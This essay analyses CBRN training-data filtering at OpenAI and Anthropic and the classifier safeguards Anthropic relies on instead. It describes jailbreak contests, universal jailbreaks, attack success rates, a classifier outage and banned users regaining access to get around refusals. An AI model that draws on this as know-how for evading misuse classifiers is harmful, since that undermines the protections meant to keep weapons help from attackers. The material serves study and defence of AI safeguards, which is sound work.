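OpenAI's researchers tested directly for an effect from filtering once, by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, which was about as good at general science and mathematics but hadn't had its biology data downsampled in the same way. They removed o4-mini's refusals too and expected it to do better in biology, but it didn't. They concluded in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that "pre-training filtering did not lead to easy wins".

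The comparison with o4-mini is probably what Kyle O'Brien meant by "OpenAI's negative results", though O'Brien didn't name a document. After Anthropic reported success with filtering in 2025, O'Brien wrote that the positive findings from both groups had become harder to reconcile with OpenAI's, and called for more public research.

If so, "negative results" is too strong. The researchers discussed the comparison under a heading about filtering, but the only difference they described between the models was the downsampling. They didn't report whether o4-mini's data had also gone through the CBRN filters. If it had, the comparison couldn't show the filters' effect, because both models would have been missing the same documents.

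A small effect from downsampling is also unsurprising. Marosi and Antal's rule for imperfect filters gives a rough idea of what to expect. Take a model with the same odds as in the earlier chess example, 9 to 1 with all the data and even with none. With half the data, its odds would be:

0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 = 5 to 1, or about 83%

Halving the data lowers this model's score by seven percentage points, while removing all of it would lower it by 40. The rule may not hold for biology, but some of OpenAI's tests had error margins of several points, so a seven-point drop could easily go unnoticed.

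The results from *Deep Ignorance* and OpenAI may therefore not conflict. O'Brien and colleagues removed almost everything they could find on a subject, while OpenAI halved some datasets and removed an undisclosed amount of other text, so the effects should differ.

OpenAI's researchers also found the comparison reassuring, because if halving the biology data made so little difference, an attacker might not gain much by giving the model more of it. This reasoning is fair for ordinary biology papers, but it doesn't apply to the documents that the CBRN filters removed, which may contain information the model couldn't have learned elsewhere.

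### The missing twin

Measuring the filter's effect would take an unfiltered twin, as it did for the protein models:

effect of the filter = score of the unfiltered twin − score of the filtered model

With any other pair, the difference in scores also includes the effects of size, design, later training and everything else that differs between the models. If a filter lowered a model's biology score by eight points and better training raised it by eight, the model would match the unfiltered one and the filter would seem to have had no effect. A filter can also seem effective when the model scores low because it is smaller.

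The same problem applies to later models. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports results on the Virology Capabilities Test, an updated version of the 350-question virology test. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, and o3 scored 43.8%. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a newer OpenAI model's score on the test as about 54% without the company's coding software. These scores are hard to reconcile with a filter that makes models ignorant of virology, but they don't show whether OpenAI filtered the data, because the same models might have scored higher if trained on unfiltered data.

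Training a twin of gpt-oss-120b would be expensive but feasible for OpenAI. The original took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, about 134 times as many as one of the *Deep Ignorance* models. At the $2 an hour assumed earlier, a twin would cost about $4.2 million. The smaller gpt-oss-20b took just over a tenth of the computing, so its twin would cost a little over $400,000, less than EleutherAI's whole contract for pretraining. Results from the smaller model might not apply exactly to the larger one, since filtering seems to have more effect as models grow.

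OpenAI could also learn something about the filter's effect without an unfiltered twin. It could continue training one copy of gpt-oss on the documents it removed and another on the same amount of unrelated text, then compare their biology scores. If the first copy improved much more, the filter had kept useful information out of the model. This test would also fill the gap in the worst-case study, and only OpenAI can run it, because only OpenAI has the removed documents.

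## Anthropic's filtering experiment and its decision against relying on filtering

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic removed text about CBRN weapons from a training corpus, pretrained models on the rest, and compared them with models trained on unfiltered data. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had released gpt-oss without an unfiltered version for such a comparison. Five days before the Anthropic report, Fortune (2025) had quoted Biderman wondering whether companies such as Anthropic filtered their training data in this way at all. Chen and colleagues answered only part of that question, because they described an experiment but didn't say whether Anthropic had used the filter for the models it sells.

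The filtered models in Anthropic's experiment did worse than unfiltered ones on weapons-related questions and about as well on nearly everything else. But by January 2026 the company had decided that filtering wasn't the right way to stop people misusing Claude for chemical and biological weapons, and an employee had publicly explained why.

### Choosing a filter

The team needed a program that could read every document in an enormous corpus and estimate how likely it was to contain harmful CBRN information. They tried several kinds:

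- A small language model, much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, which they fine-tuned on examples of harmful and harmless text.
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a far larger model, with written instructions about what to flag.
- A model specialised in harmful CBRN text, paired with an ordinary one. If the specialist found a document much easier to predict than the ordinary model did, the document probably resembled the harmful text.
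- FastText, a very cheap method that looks only at words and pairs of neighbouring words.
- A list of dangerous names, which scored a document by how densely those names occurred in it.

The first method came from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, the models that screen Claude's prompts and answers. Mrinank Sharma, lead author of the paper on those classifiers, also co-wrote the filtering study.

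To compare the methods, the researchers needed documents already known to be harmful or harmless. They had none, so they generated them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A version without refusals answered WMDP questions to produce the harmful documents, and the ordinary version answered MMLU's chemistry and biology questions to produce the harmless ones.

They scored most of the classifiers with a measure called F1. It combines precision, the share of flagged documents that really are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful documents that the classifier flags:

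F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, with 0.96 out of a possible 1, and the small fine-tuned model came second with 0.94. Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the whole corpus would have cost too much, so Anthropic used the small model instead.

A classifier with an F1 score of 0.94 on a test set might be less precise on the web, where harmful documents may be rarer. Suppose a test has 100 harmful documents and 100 harmless ones, and a classifier flags 94 of the harmful documents and 6 of the harmless ones. Its precision and recall are both 94%, so its F1 score is 0.94. If it made mistakes at the same rates on 100,000 web documents, of which only 100 were harmful, it would flag 94 harmful documents and 5,994 harmless ones.

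The real filter probably did better than that. The researchers could make it stricter or more lenient by changing the probability threshold for removing a document, and when they read samples of the flagged text, they found the kind of information they wanted to remove. But they didn't publish the filter's error rate on real documents or the share of the corpus it removed.

They also tried adding the list of names to the small model. This made no consistent difference, perhaps because the small model already caught most of the documents containing those names. When they instead added Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second step, models trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the weapons-related questions than models trained on unfiltered data.

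This result is strange because the classifier had performed best in the earlier test. Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differ too much from the invented ones in that test. They also think harmfulness is hard to define in instructions, whereas a model trained on labelled examples can learn distinctions that nobody wrote down. The test may also have overstated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's performance, since the same model had written the documents it was judging. The slight rise in scores could easily be due to chance.

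O'Brien and colleagues built a two-step filter that worked about as well as the alternatives, so two-step filters are not inherently bad. Their second step used a fine-tuned classifier rather than a prompted one.

### Training the pairs

Both models in each pair trained on the same number of examples, because the researchers replaced the documents the filter removed with others from a larger pool. This makes the comparison much more informative than OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o4-mini, two models that differed in many ways. However, Chen and colleagues described the size of the models behind their main result only as "medium" and didn't disclose how much text the models trained on.

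WMDP questions measured the harmful knowledge. The tests of harmless ability covered MMLU as a whole, its chemistry and biology questions, mathematics, code and prose. For prose and code, the team measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, and converted it so that 1 would mean no change:

score = 2 − (perplexity with filtering ÷ perplexity without filtering)

If filtering raised a model's perplexity from 10 to 10.1, the score would be 0.99.

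Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with stricter and more lenient filters. Filtering didn't seem to hurt four of the five harmless abilities, and the results for mathematics were too noisy to show a pattern. Filters that were too strict mainly harmed ordinary chemistry and biology. They didn't report virology separately, so their results can't show whether the filter did the kind of damage that made RMU a problem for vaccine researchers.

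### Three questions in a hundred

At the setting the team chose, filtering lowered accuracy on the WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the share of measured knowledge removed was:

(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 33%

This figure, from the summary at the top of the post, is correct but easy to misread. The unfiltered model answered about 34% of questions correctly, and the filtered model about 31%.

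The scores can also be used to estimate how much each model knew, assuming that it knew some of the answers and guessed the rest. A model that knew every answer would score 75 points above guessing, so the unfiltered model knew about 12% of the answers (8.7 ÷ 75) and the filtered one about 8% (5.8 ÷ 75). By this estimate, the filter removed about a third of the model's knowledge, but the unfiltered model knew few of the answers to begin with.

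Each score has a published margin of 0.4 points. If the two errors are independent, the true share is probably between 28% and 39%, so the effect looks real. The result may still slightly overstate the effect, because the researchers picked this setting from several.

O'Brien and colleagues' filters removed more than Anthropic's, cutting above-chance accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 42% to 50%, though on a version of the test with answers that were harder to guess. Their unfiltered model scored 18 points above chance, about twice the margin of Anthropic's. Neither experiment shows how the same filter would affect a model as knowledgeable as Claude Opus 4.

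Chen and colleagues didn't try to restore the missing knowledge. They left the question of how much of filtering's benefit would survive fine-tuning, or a prompt containing the information, to future work and cited O'Brien and colleagues, who had just tested both.

### What came from outside

The researchers used WMDP, an outside benchmark, for the final test of the models and as the source of the questions behind the invented harmful documents. This is mildly circular, because they chose among classifiers partly by how well they recognised answers to questions from the test itself. Separate questions for each purpose would have given a cleaner result.

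Outside criticism of unlearning also helps explain why Anthropic tried filtering, because it gave the company a reason not to use unlearning. Chen and colleagues cited the papers by Łucki and colleagues and by Deeb and Roger as evidence that removing knowledge after pretraining is difficult, and they presented filtering as a way to deal with the problem at its source.

O'Brien and colleagues submitted *Deep Ignorance* eleven days before Anthropic's post. That was too little time to build the classifiers, pretrain several pairs of models and write up the results, so the paper can't have prompted the experiment. Chen and colleagues cited *Deep Ignorance* as concurrent work. O'Brien was pleased that both teams had reached the same broad conclusion with different methods. Their agreement is stronger evidence because neither team seems to have copied the other.

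Anthropic built its own version of filtering, tested it with an outside benchmark and used outside research to justify it. This doesn't show whether Anthropic filtered the training data of the models it released to the public.

### Had Anthropic already filtered Claude Opus 4?

In an online discussion in January 2026, one commenter claimed that Anthropic had filtered some CBRN material out of the training data for Claude Opus 4, hoping to keep the model below the threshold for stricter protections, but that the model didn't end up conclusively below it. According to the commenter, the company then looked into filtering the data for more capable models and found that it would have to remove too much biology and chemistry.

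Anthropic could not conclusively show that Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a planning exercise in which people with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, while people who also had Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%. The second score was about 2.5 times the first, and Anthropic had set 2.8 times as the highest acceptable ratio. The company decided that the result was too close to this limit to rule out the danger.

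The same card contains almost nothing about the filter. Anthropic wrote that it had used several cleaning and filtering methods, "including deduplication and classification". Classification could mean a CBRN filter or equally a filter for spam or badly written text. In its account of the CBRN tests, Anthropic doesn't mention missing data as a reason for any score.

One result looks like what a filter might produce. On 33 questions about biological weapons, Claude Opus 4 beat human experts on 17, while two earlier Claude models had each beaten them on 18. The new model had improved at long tasks with tools but not at recalling this material. However, Anthropic considered the test unreliable because people had graded the answers by hand, and Claude Opus 4 did slightly better than its predecessor on a separate virology test. Without an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data, we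 can't distinguish a filter's effect from noise.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), published the same month, argued that Claude Opus 4 was safe enough to release. The argument relied on classifiers, refusal training, checks on trusted users and rewards for people who report jailbreaks. The redacted public version doesn't mention pretraining filtering, so if Anthropic did filter the model's data, it apparently didn't count the filter as part of the case for release. The report does mention WMDP, as one test of whether the classifiers covered a wide enough range of questions.

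Clearer evidence came in February 2026, when Anthropic noted in its *Risk Report* (2026), beneath the test results for Claude Opus 4.6, that its models' capabilities "were somewhat hampered by our deliberate removal of some training data". It had removed the data to lower dangerous capabilities, so Anthropic has filtered for this purpose for at least one recent model. This makes the commenter's claim about Claude Opus 4 more believable, though it doesn't confirm it.

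Anthropic presented the removal as a caveat, adding that a sophisticated attacker with the weights could plausibly undo it by fine-tuning. The test scores might therefore understate what such an attacker could get out of the model. Anthropic's published list of protections against known chemical and biological weapons doesn't include filtering, although one item is redacted.

Whatever Anthropic removed, Claude Opus 4.6 still scored 48.3% on the Virology Capabilities Test, more than twice the expert average.

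### Small effects from narrow filtering

Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained the company's reasons in a post on X. (A different Wei led the tests of Evo 2.) Jerry Wei began by granting the main advantage of filtering, which is that jailbreaks and stolen weights would matter much less if the model had nothing dangerous to reveal. Wei later admitted that a thief could fine-tune the knowledge back in. That weakens the advantage, at least for theft, since someone able to steal a leading model's weights could probably also fine-tune them.

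Wei's first reason was that removing only very specific information, such as text directly about chemical and biological weapons, had relatively small effects on what models could do in those fields. Broader filtering had mixed results.

Readers found this hard to reconcile with the positive report from August, and one asked what had changed. Very little may have changed. The fall from 33.7% to 30.8%, a 33% reduction in accuracy above chance, suggests that filtering does something, but the effect is small if one needs to be sure that a model can't help with a weapon. Wei may also have had other experiments in mind, including some on larger models, but Anthropic hasn't published them.

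O'Brien replied that anecdotes from people at leading companies were useful, but the field needed more evidence before changing its view of filtering in either direction. O'Brien wanted to know how much harmless knowledge related to the dangerous subject the models had lost, and whether Anthropic had used a simple list of words or a filter with several stages. It was also unclear whether the tests resembled textbook questions or practical work, and whether Anthropic had run all of these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

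If Wei was describing the August experiment, some of O'Brien's questions already had public answers. The researchers had trained the models, used a single fine-tuned classifier and tested the models with multiple-choice questions. They had found no significant loss in ordinary chemistry and biology. There are no public answers to O'Brien's questions for the broader filters.

Another, more suspicious commenter thought Anthropic had probably just moved on to cheaper safeguards and hadn't found anything that contradicted the August results. The commenter noted that several of Wei's statements were predictions, and that Wei had conceded that more research might have brought more progress. This is a fair criticism of the evidence, but there is also no evidence that Anthropic's motive was cost.

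For a closed model, a small effect is a good reason not to depend on a filter, but little reason to do without one, since the August filter did no measurable harm to the models' other abilities. Anthropic seems to remove some data and rely on other measures, which is consistent with both findings.

A filter this weak would be nearly useless for an open model, because a model that gets 31 questions right instead of 34 would help an attacker almost as much as the unfiltered model. Wei's first reason therefore counts against narrow filters for open models but does not rule out aggressive ones like those in *Deep Ignorance*.

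### The cost to science

Wei's second reason explains why Anthropic didn't filter more aggressively. Wei expected that the company would have to remove a very broad range of biology and chemistry to make Claude truly unhelpful with weapons, which would make the model much less useful to scientists. Wei wasn't sure the reduction in risk would justify that loss.

O'Brien agreed that a naive filter would be hard to make precise, but thought it was too early to say how precise a better one could be. The *Deep Ignorance* filters had reduced models' scores on one version of the WMDP test to chance without much effect on their scores in high-school and college biology. O'Brien attributed this partly to the harmless biology text that replaced the removed documents. Anthropic's researchers had also replaced the documents they removed, but they drew the replacements from a general pool, so choosing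 them more carefully might have allowed a stricter filter.

But college biology is a low standard for Claude, because Anthropic wants its models to help with research, and a model could pass every college biology exam and still be useless to a virologist. Nobody measured how much knowledge of virology the *Deep Ignorance* filters removed. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* raises the possibility that some dual-use abilities are so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

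O'Brien's answer to this was to build two models. The developer would pretrain one on filtered data, then continue training a copy of it on the removed documents. Only registered users, such as biologists, would have access to the copy. O'Brien guessed that the filtered model would suit more than 99% of users, since most people don't need advanced virology.

Anthropic has since called filtering "a blunt instrument" because offering two versions would mean training two separate models, at a prohibitive cost. That is a good objection to training each version from scratch, but under O'Brien's proposal the two versions would share the expensive part of training. The copy would need only the extra training at the end, which was cheap both in Maiwald and colleagues' protein models and in the most advanced of Marosi and Antal's language models. These results suggest that it is harder to keep knowledge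 out of an open model, but easier for a company to restore it for chosen customers.

The restored copy might still be somewhat worse than a model that had learned the subject from the beginning, as Marosi and Antal's filtered model was at Rust. The developer would also have to turn both models into assistants, test them for safety and run them as services. Nobody has published an estimate of what this would cost for a model the size of Claude.

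Anthropic offers different levels of access in another way. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights, Anthropic explained when it released them in June 2026, but Fable 5, the version open to everyone, has additional safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. The company also exempts some customers from its biological classifiers. By February 2026 it had given one large life-sciences company up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other people had them too, not counting users with US security clearances. This is a small number for a service as popular as Claude, and it gives some support to O'Brien's guess about how few people need the dual-use version. (It could also mean that many people who need it haven't applied or didn't get through the checks.)

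Wei's most convincing argument against relying on filtering for a closed model is that it removes useful scientific knowledge, because the company running the model can restrict dangerous answers without making the model ignorant. The argument would be even stronger with published results on how much scientific knowledge a broad filter removes.

Filtering an open model deprives scientists of just as much useful knowledge, but the developer has no classifier to use instead. It may have to choose between a model that is worse at virology and one that anyone can use to learn dangerous virology. O'Brien's two-model plan could help here too, with the company releasing the filtered weights and offering the restored copy only through its own service. Finer filtering, such as the removal of individual tokens that Rathi and Radford tested, might also preserve more of the useful knowledge.

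### When the model can look things up

Wei's last reason was that a model doesn't have to remember something it can look up, so Wei expected filtering to lose value as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic had also tried to filter out data relevant to this, but that didn't give the company enough assurance against misuse. Wei described this data too briefly to make clear what it was. A commenter asked what "enough" meant, and whether Anthropic was holding filtering to a higher standard than its other safeguards.

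Another participant in the discussion made a stronger version of the objection. Even if a filter removed all dangerous knowledge, damaged nothing else and survived every attempt at fine-tuning, a model with a search engine could still find the dangerous information, read it and reason about it. To prevent this, the developer would have to train the model not to do it, or monitor the model and intervene. A developer who could do either reliably wouldn't need the filter.

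The word "reliably" matters there because classifiers miss some attacks. When they do, an unfiltered model can answer from memory, while a filtered one has to search first. In a closed service, the classifiers can also check the search terms and the pages that come back, which gives them more chances to detect the attack. Filtering would then add some protection as a second layer, even though it couldn't stop a determined attacker by itself. Nobody seems to have measured how much it adds in this situation.

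Classifiers also protect only the conversations they run on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a large gap in that coverage, which Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. If the hazardous knowledge had been absent from the model itself, that protection would have extended to those chats.

Even so, the tool-use objection is a good reason for a closed developer not to make filtering its main defence. Wei preferred Constitutional Classifiers, partly because Anthropic can update them when someone finds a new jailbreak, whereas it can't revise a filter after pretraining.

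The same objection is stronger against filtering in open models, because nobody monitors the searches of a model that runs on a private computer. O'Brien now thinks *Deep Ignorance* underestimated this problem.

Wei's alternative doesn't help here, since an attacker with the weights can leave out any classifier. The tool-use objection is not a reason for an open-weight developer to release an unfiltered model. A developer who accepts the objection can still filter to make the attacker's work harder, or can decide not to release the weights.

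Wei limited the argument to chemical and biological weapons. Wei thought the benefits of filtering might outweigh its drawbacks for subjects with few legitimate uses, or for research papers on how to control AI systems. In August, Chen and colleagues had similarly proposed removing papers that describe how an AI could deceive or sabotage its developers, so that a model would be less able, and perhaps less inclined, to do so.

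### Claude models in 2026

Anthropic's descriptions of its newer models add little about the filter. For Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the company repeated the general line about cleaning and filtering from the Claude Opus 4 card, and it used much the same words for Claude Sonnet 5.5 in September 2026. It is unclear from these documents alone whether Anthropic still removes CBRN text, has stopped, or has expanded the practice since the risk report.

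If Anthropic does still remove some hazardous training data, the removal hasn't kept its models below the threshold that Claude Opus 4 may have crossed. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons, and applied the same level of protection as for an earlier model. In September, it judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. In its account of Mythos 5, the company had also concluded that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Anthropic responds to all of these judgements by restricting what people can get out of the model.

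Anthropic has experimented more openly with limiting what a model learns about cybersecurity. According to ITPro, the company said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" Claude Opus 4.7's cyber capabilities during training. It didn't say whether this involved filtering, unlearning or something else. For Claude Opus 5, it took the milder step of leaving out training aimed specifically at cyber tasks. The model could still learn about security from ordinary text and code, so this differs from removing knowledge.

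Claude Opus 5 became good at finding security flaws anyway. According to Quartz (2026), it found them 79.4% of the time in one of Anthropic's tests, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. It was much worse at turning the flaws into working attacks, producing 4 to Mythos 5's 13. Anthropic attributed the model's cyber skill to its general improvement, the same process that Marosi and Antal observed in chess and programming. Withholding the training may have contributed to the gap in working attacks, but the two models also differed in other ways that could explain part of it.

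## Refusals and classifiers in place of removal

Anthropic's main protection against chemical and biological misuse of Claude is a set of classifiers, which Jerry Wei preferred to data filtering partly because the company can update them after pretraining. OpenAI also uses classifiers, combined with refusal training. Both companies try to catch dangerous requests and answers as they occur, regardless of what hazardous information the model has learned.

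Refusal training alone does surprisingly little against determined attackers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, took a sample of prompts from an attack contest and tried them on several versions of Claude. About 16% worked on a model with no safety training, and about 14% on one with refusal training. Adding a classifier that screened prompts lowered this to 2%, and adding another that screened answers lowered it to 0.5%. (Even the unprotected model's figure is low, probably because many of the prompts no longer asked quite what they were supposed to.)

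### From written rules to a stopped answer

The developers start with a constitution, a list of rules about what to allow and block. For chemical weapons, the rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry and block help with purifying restricted chemicals.

A language model without refusal training then writes thousands of requests and answers for each category. Other programs translate and paraphrase these examples or rewrite them in the style of known attacks. The developers add harmless requests from contractors so that the classifiers learn not to flag ordinary questions. To cover a new danger, the developers edit the rules and generate new examples.

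In the original system, one classifier reads the user's prompt and another reads the answer as Claude writes it. After every token, the second classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system follows a simple rule:

stop at the first token where P(complete answer is harmful) > threshold

If the threshold is 50% and the classifier's estimates that the answer will be harmful are 3%, 10%, 35% and 62% after four successive tokens, the answer stops at the fourth. During training, every partial answer has the same label as the complete one, so the classifier learns to recognise early whether an answer will be harmful. Because the classifier doesn't have to wait for the complete answer, users can still watch a harmless one appear word by word.

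### Thousands of hours of attacks

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and 183 actively took part. The attackers sought a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly every question in a field. They had ten questions about CBRN weapons and could earn up to $15,000. The researchers estimated that the attackers spent 4,720 hours in total, but they report "more than 3,000 hours" because the low end of their range was 3,242.

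None of the 113 reports attackers submitted answered all ten questions in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. The most successful attacker answered six questions in full detail across all their attempts. One report seemed to succeed completely, but only because a software error let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier triggered.

The researchers also considered what a 60% success rate would mean for a long project. In a simplified version of their calculation, an attacker needs detailed answers at ten steps and has an independent 60% chance at each:

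0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006, or 0.6%

The steps aren't really independent, because an attacker who finds a method that works on one question will try it on the next. Sharma and colleagues offer the model only as an illustration.

The prototype was impractical to deploy because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A later version, built to block information about chemical weapons, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, though it increased the cost of running the model by 23.7%. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Its narrow subject helped keep refusals down; with rules for all CBRN weapons, the improved classifiers wrongly flagged about 1.74% of traffic.

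Anthropic then let the public attack a version focused on chemical weapons for a week. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of the method and results, reports that 339 people got past at least one of eight questions, spending about 3,700 hours between them. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The contest was easier than a real attack in one respect, because an automatic grader showed participants when an answer was good enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to find that out in a laboratory.

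### A cheaper second version

The original classifiers scored prompts and answers separately, so they missed some exchanges in which the prompt and answer look dangerous only when read together. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced them with one classifier that reads the answer alongside the prompt. This caught more attacks but used 50% more compute.

To bring the cost down, the team put a linear probe in front. The probe reuses numbers that Claude computes anyway, so it costs almost nothing. For one open model, the researchers estimated about 377,000 operations per token for a probe, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe watches all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to the larger classifier. For those exchanges, the system combines the two:

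final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The table compares four versions. In the table, a serious vulnerability is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gave.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
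| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The evidence for large savings in computing is convincing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system uses about 1% of the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4.

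The evidence for better protection is weaker. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities, and there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none by luck. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the rewards changed between contests. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version in about 1,700 hours, but experts working outside the contest used automated tools and a lot of effort to find some for the version with two classifiers and no probe.

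### Anthropic's argument for releasing Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's safety policy required it to make Claude Opus 4 "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" its CBRN abilities. In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic interpreted this as requiring significant obstacles along the most likely paths to harm. It did not try to quantify the remaining risk because it saw no solid statistics on which to base an estimate.

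The argument assumes that an attacker would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and therefore a universal jailbreak that keeps working without making the model much less capable. Such jailbreaks are hard to find. The four people who got answers to all eight questions in the public contest needed at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average. The answers they got were usually less detailed than an unprotected model's, although contestants had little reason to improve an answer once it passed.

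When someone finds a jailbreak, Anthropic expects to learn about it. It pays up to $26,000 for reports, hires firms to monitor forums and black markets, and runs slower, more powerful classifiers over past conversations. It can then train a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and test it in an hour or two, though deploying it may take days. In one experiment, training on variations of earlier attacks lowered the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%.

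Anthropic predicted that an effective public jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. Over a 60-day project, that could give an attacker 6 to 12 days to ask anything. The protection therefore depends heavily on the assumption that attackers need continuing advice and can't save up their questions. Anthropic admitted that this assumption might be wrong and that it was less sure of the protection against people who need only a little help.

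The company also conceded that its largest tests used earlier classifiers, and that the ones it deployed were smaller and tuned to raise fewer false alarms. It relied more on automated checks for these newer classifiers, which blocked 64.6% of WMDP questions or Claude's answers to them, 72.3% of the Virology Capabilities Test, and everything in an internal trial about planning an attack. Anthropic hadn't aimed for 100% on the two outside tests because both leave out the most dangerous questions.

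### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI's protections are broadly similar. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trains the model to refuse harmful requests and adds classifiers when it deploys the model. It has also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. The card's description of the training data mentions filtering to reduce personal information but not the CBRN filters used for GPT-4o and gpt-oss.

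Cunningham and colleagues describe how OpenAI has used two classifiers in sequence for biology. A fast one checks whether a conversation is about biology, and if it is, a second one that uses more compute examines it. Anthropic's probe looks for harmful content from the start. OpenAI has also added classifiers that use the model's internal activations, much like Anthropic's probes, to guard against cyberattacks.

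An outside test of Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, shows how hard it is to separate safe requests from dangerous ones. SecureBio found that the model answered 99% of safe biology prompts but refused only 66% of high-risk ones. The best models on this test refuse more than 90% of the high-risk prompts.

Google belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members said in 2025 that they relied more on safeguards that act after release. Google DeepMind therefore probably takes a similar approach with its Gemini models.

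### Weaker models for most people, fewer limits for some

A classifier can send a question to another model instead of ending the conversation. HLTH (2026) reported that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent certain sensitive questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The user still gets an answer, but from a model that is less capable in biology.

Anthropic deliberately had the first version of this filter block almost all biology, because the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). AI researchers objected at once, pharmaphorum reported in *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules and retraining the classifier, and in August it announced a change that cut diversions to a weaker model by about 85%. Fable 5 now handles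 most questions about lab results or symptoms. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research.

So a virologist without special access is in much the same position as one using an unlearned model, except that Opus 5 is far more capable than any model treated with RMU. That capability is also a weakness of rerouting, because Anthropic treats Opus 5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons. Even this weaker model therefore needs its own classifiers.

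Both companies make exceptions for scientists they have vetted. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers selected institutions a less restricted service after reviewing their biosafety and security controls. In describing the program, OpenAI concedes that its standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some researchers. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives life-science professionals access to several Claude models, including Mythos, with looser limits on biology. Under its May 2025 exemption rules, Anthropic assessed an organisation's legitimacy and information security, then monitored for stolen credentials.

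### Eleven months with the classifiers off

In May 2025, Anthropic wrote that an outage of its output classifiers would be somewhat worse than a period when a universal jailbreak was available, and that it expected such outages to be rare. It also promised to check that its safeguards worked consistently across its products. A gap opened that same month, and the company did not close it until April 2026.

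The gap affected platforms on which contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking there, according to The Next Web's account of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. About 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about.

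The setting had also switched off logging of flagged conversations, so none of the later layers described in the May 2025 argument could work. Anthropic had to go back to the raw transcripts and have Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own staff, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate testing.

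The review found 62 transcripts in 133 million exchanges, which suggests that the failure did little or no harm, provided the review caught most of the relevant transcripts. Anthropic nonetheless raised its earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though it still called the risk low, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document. The failure had a mundane cause. The classifier worked, but the software around it did not act on its warnings, as also happened with the 128 extra tokens in the first contest.

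### Research that a classifier cannot sort

Some biology is hard to classify as harmful or benign even when the safeguards work as intended. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases of working scientists who used Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned their accounts but does not assert that any of them meant harm.

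The classifiers worked in two of the cases. They blocked a grant application for work that would make a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous, and they limited a researcher working on bird flu to Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help over several weeks and thousands of messages. But the operators of the platform behind the grant application regained access within days of the ban, and they sent another company's model requests that Claude would refuse.

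In the third case, Opus 5 took about an hour to draft an entire grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The classifier did not block it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen it.

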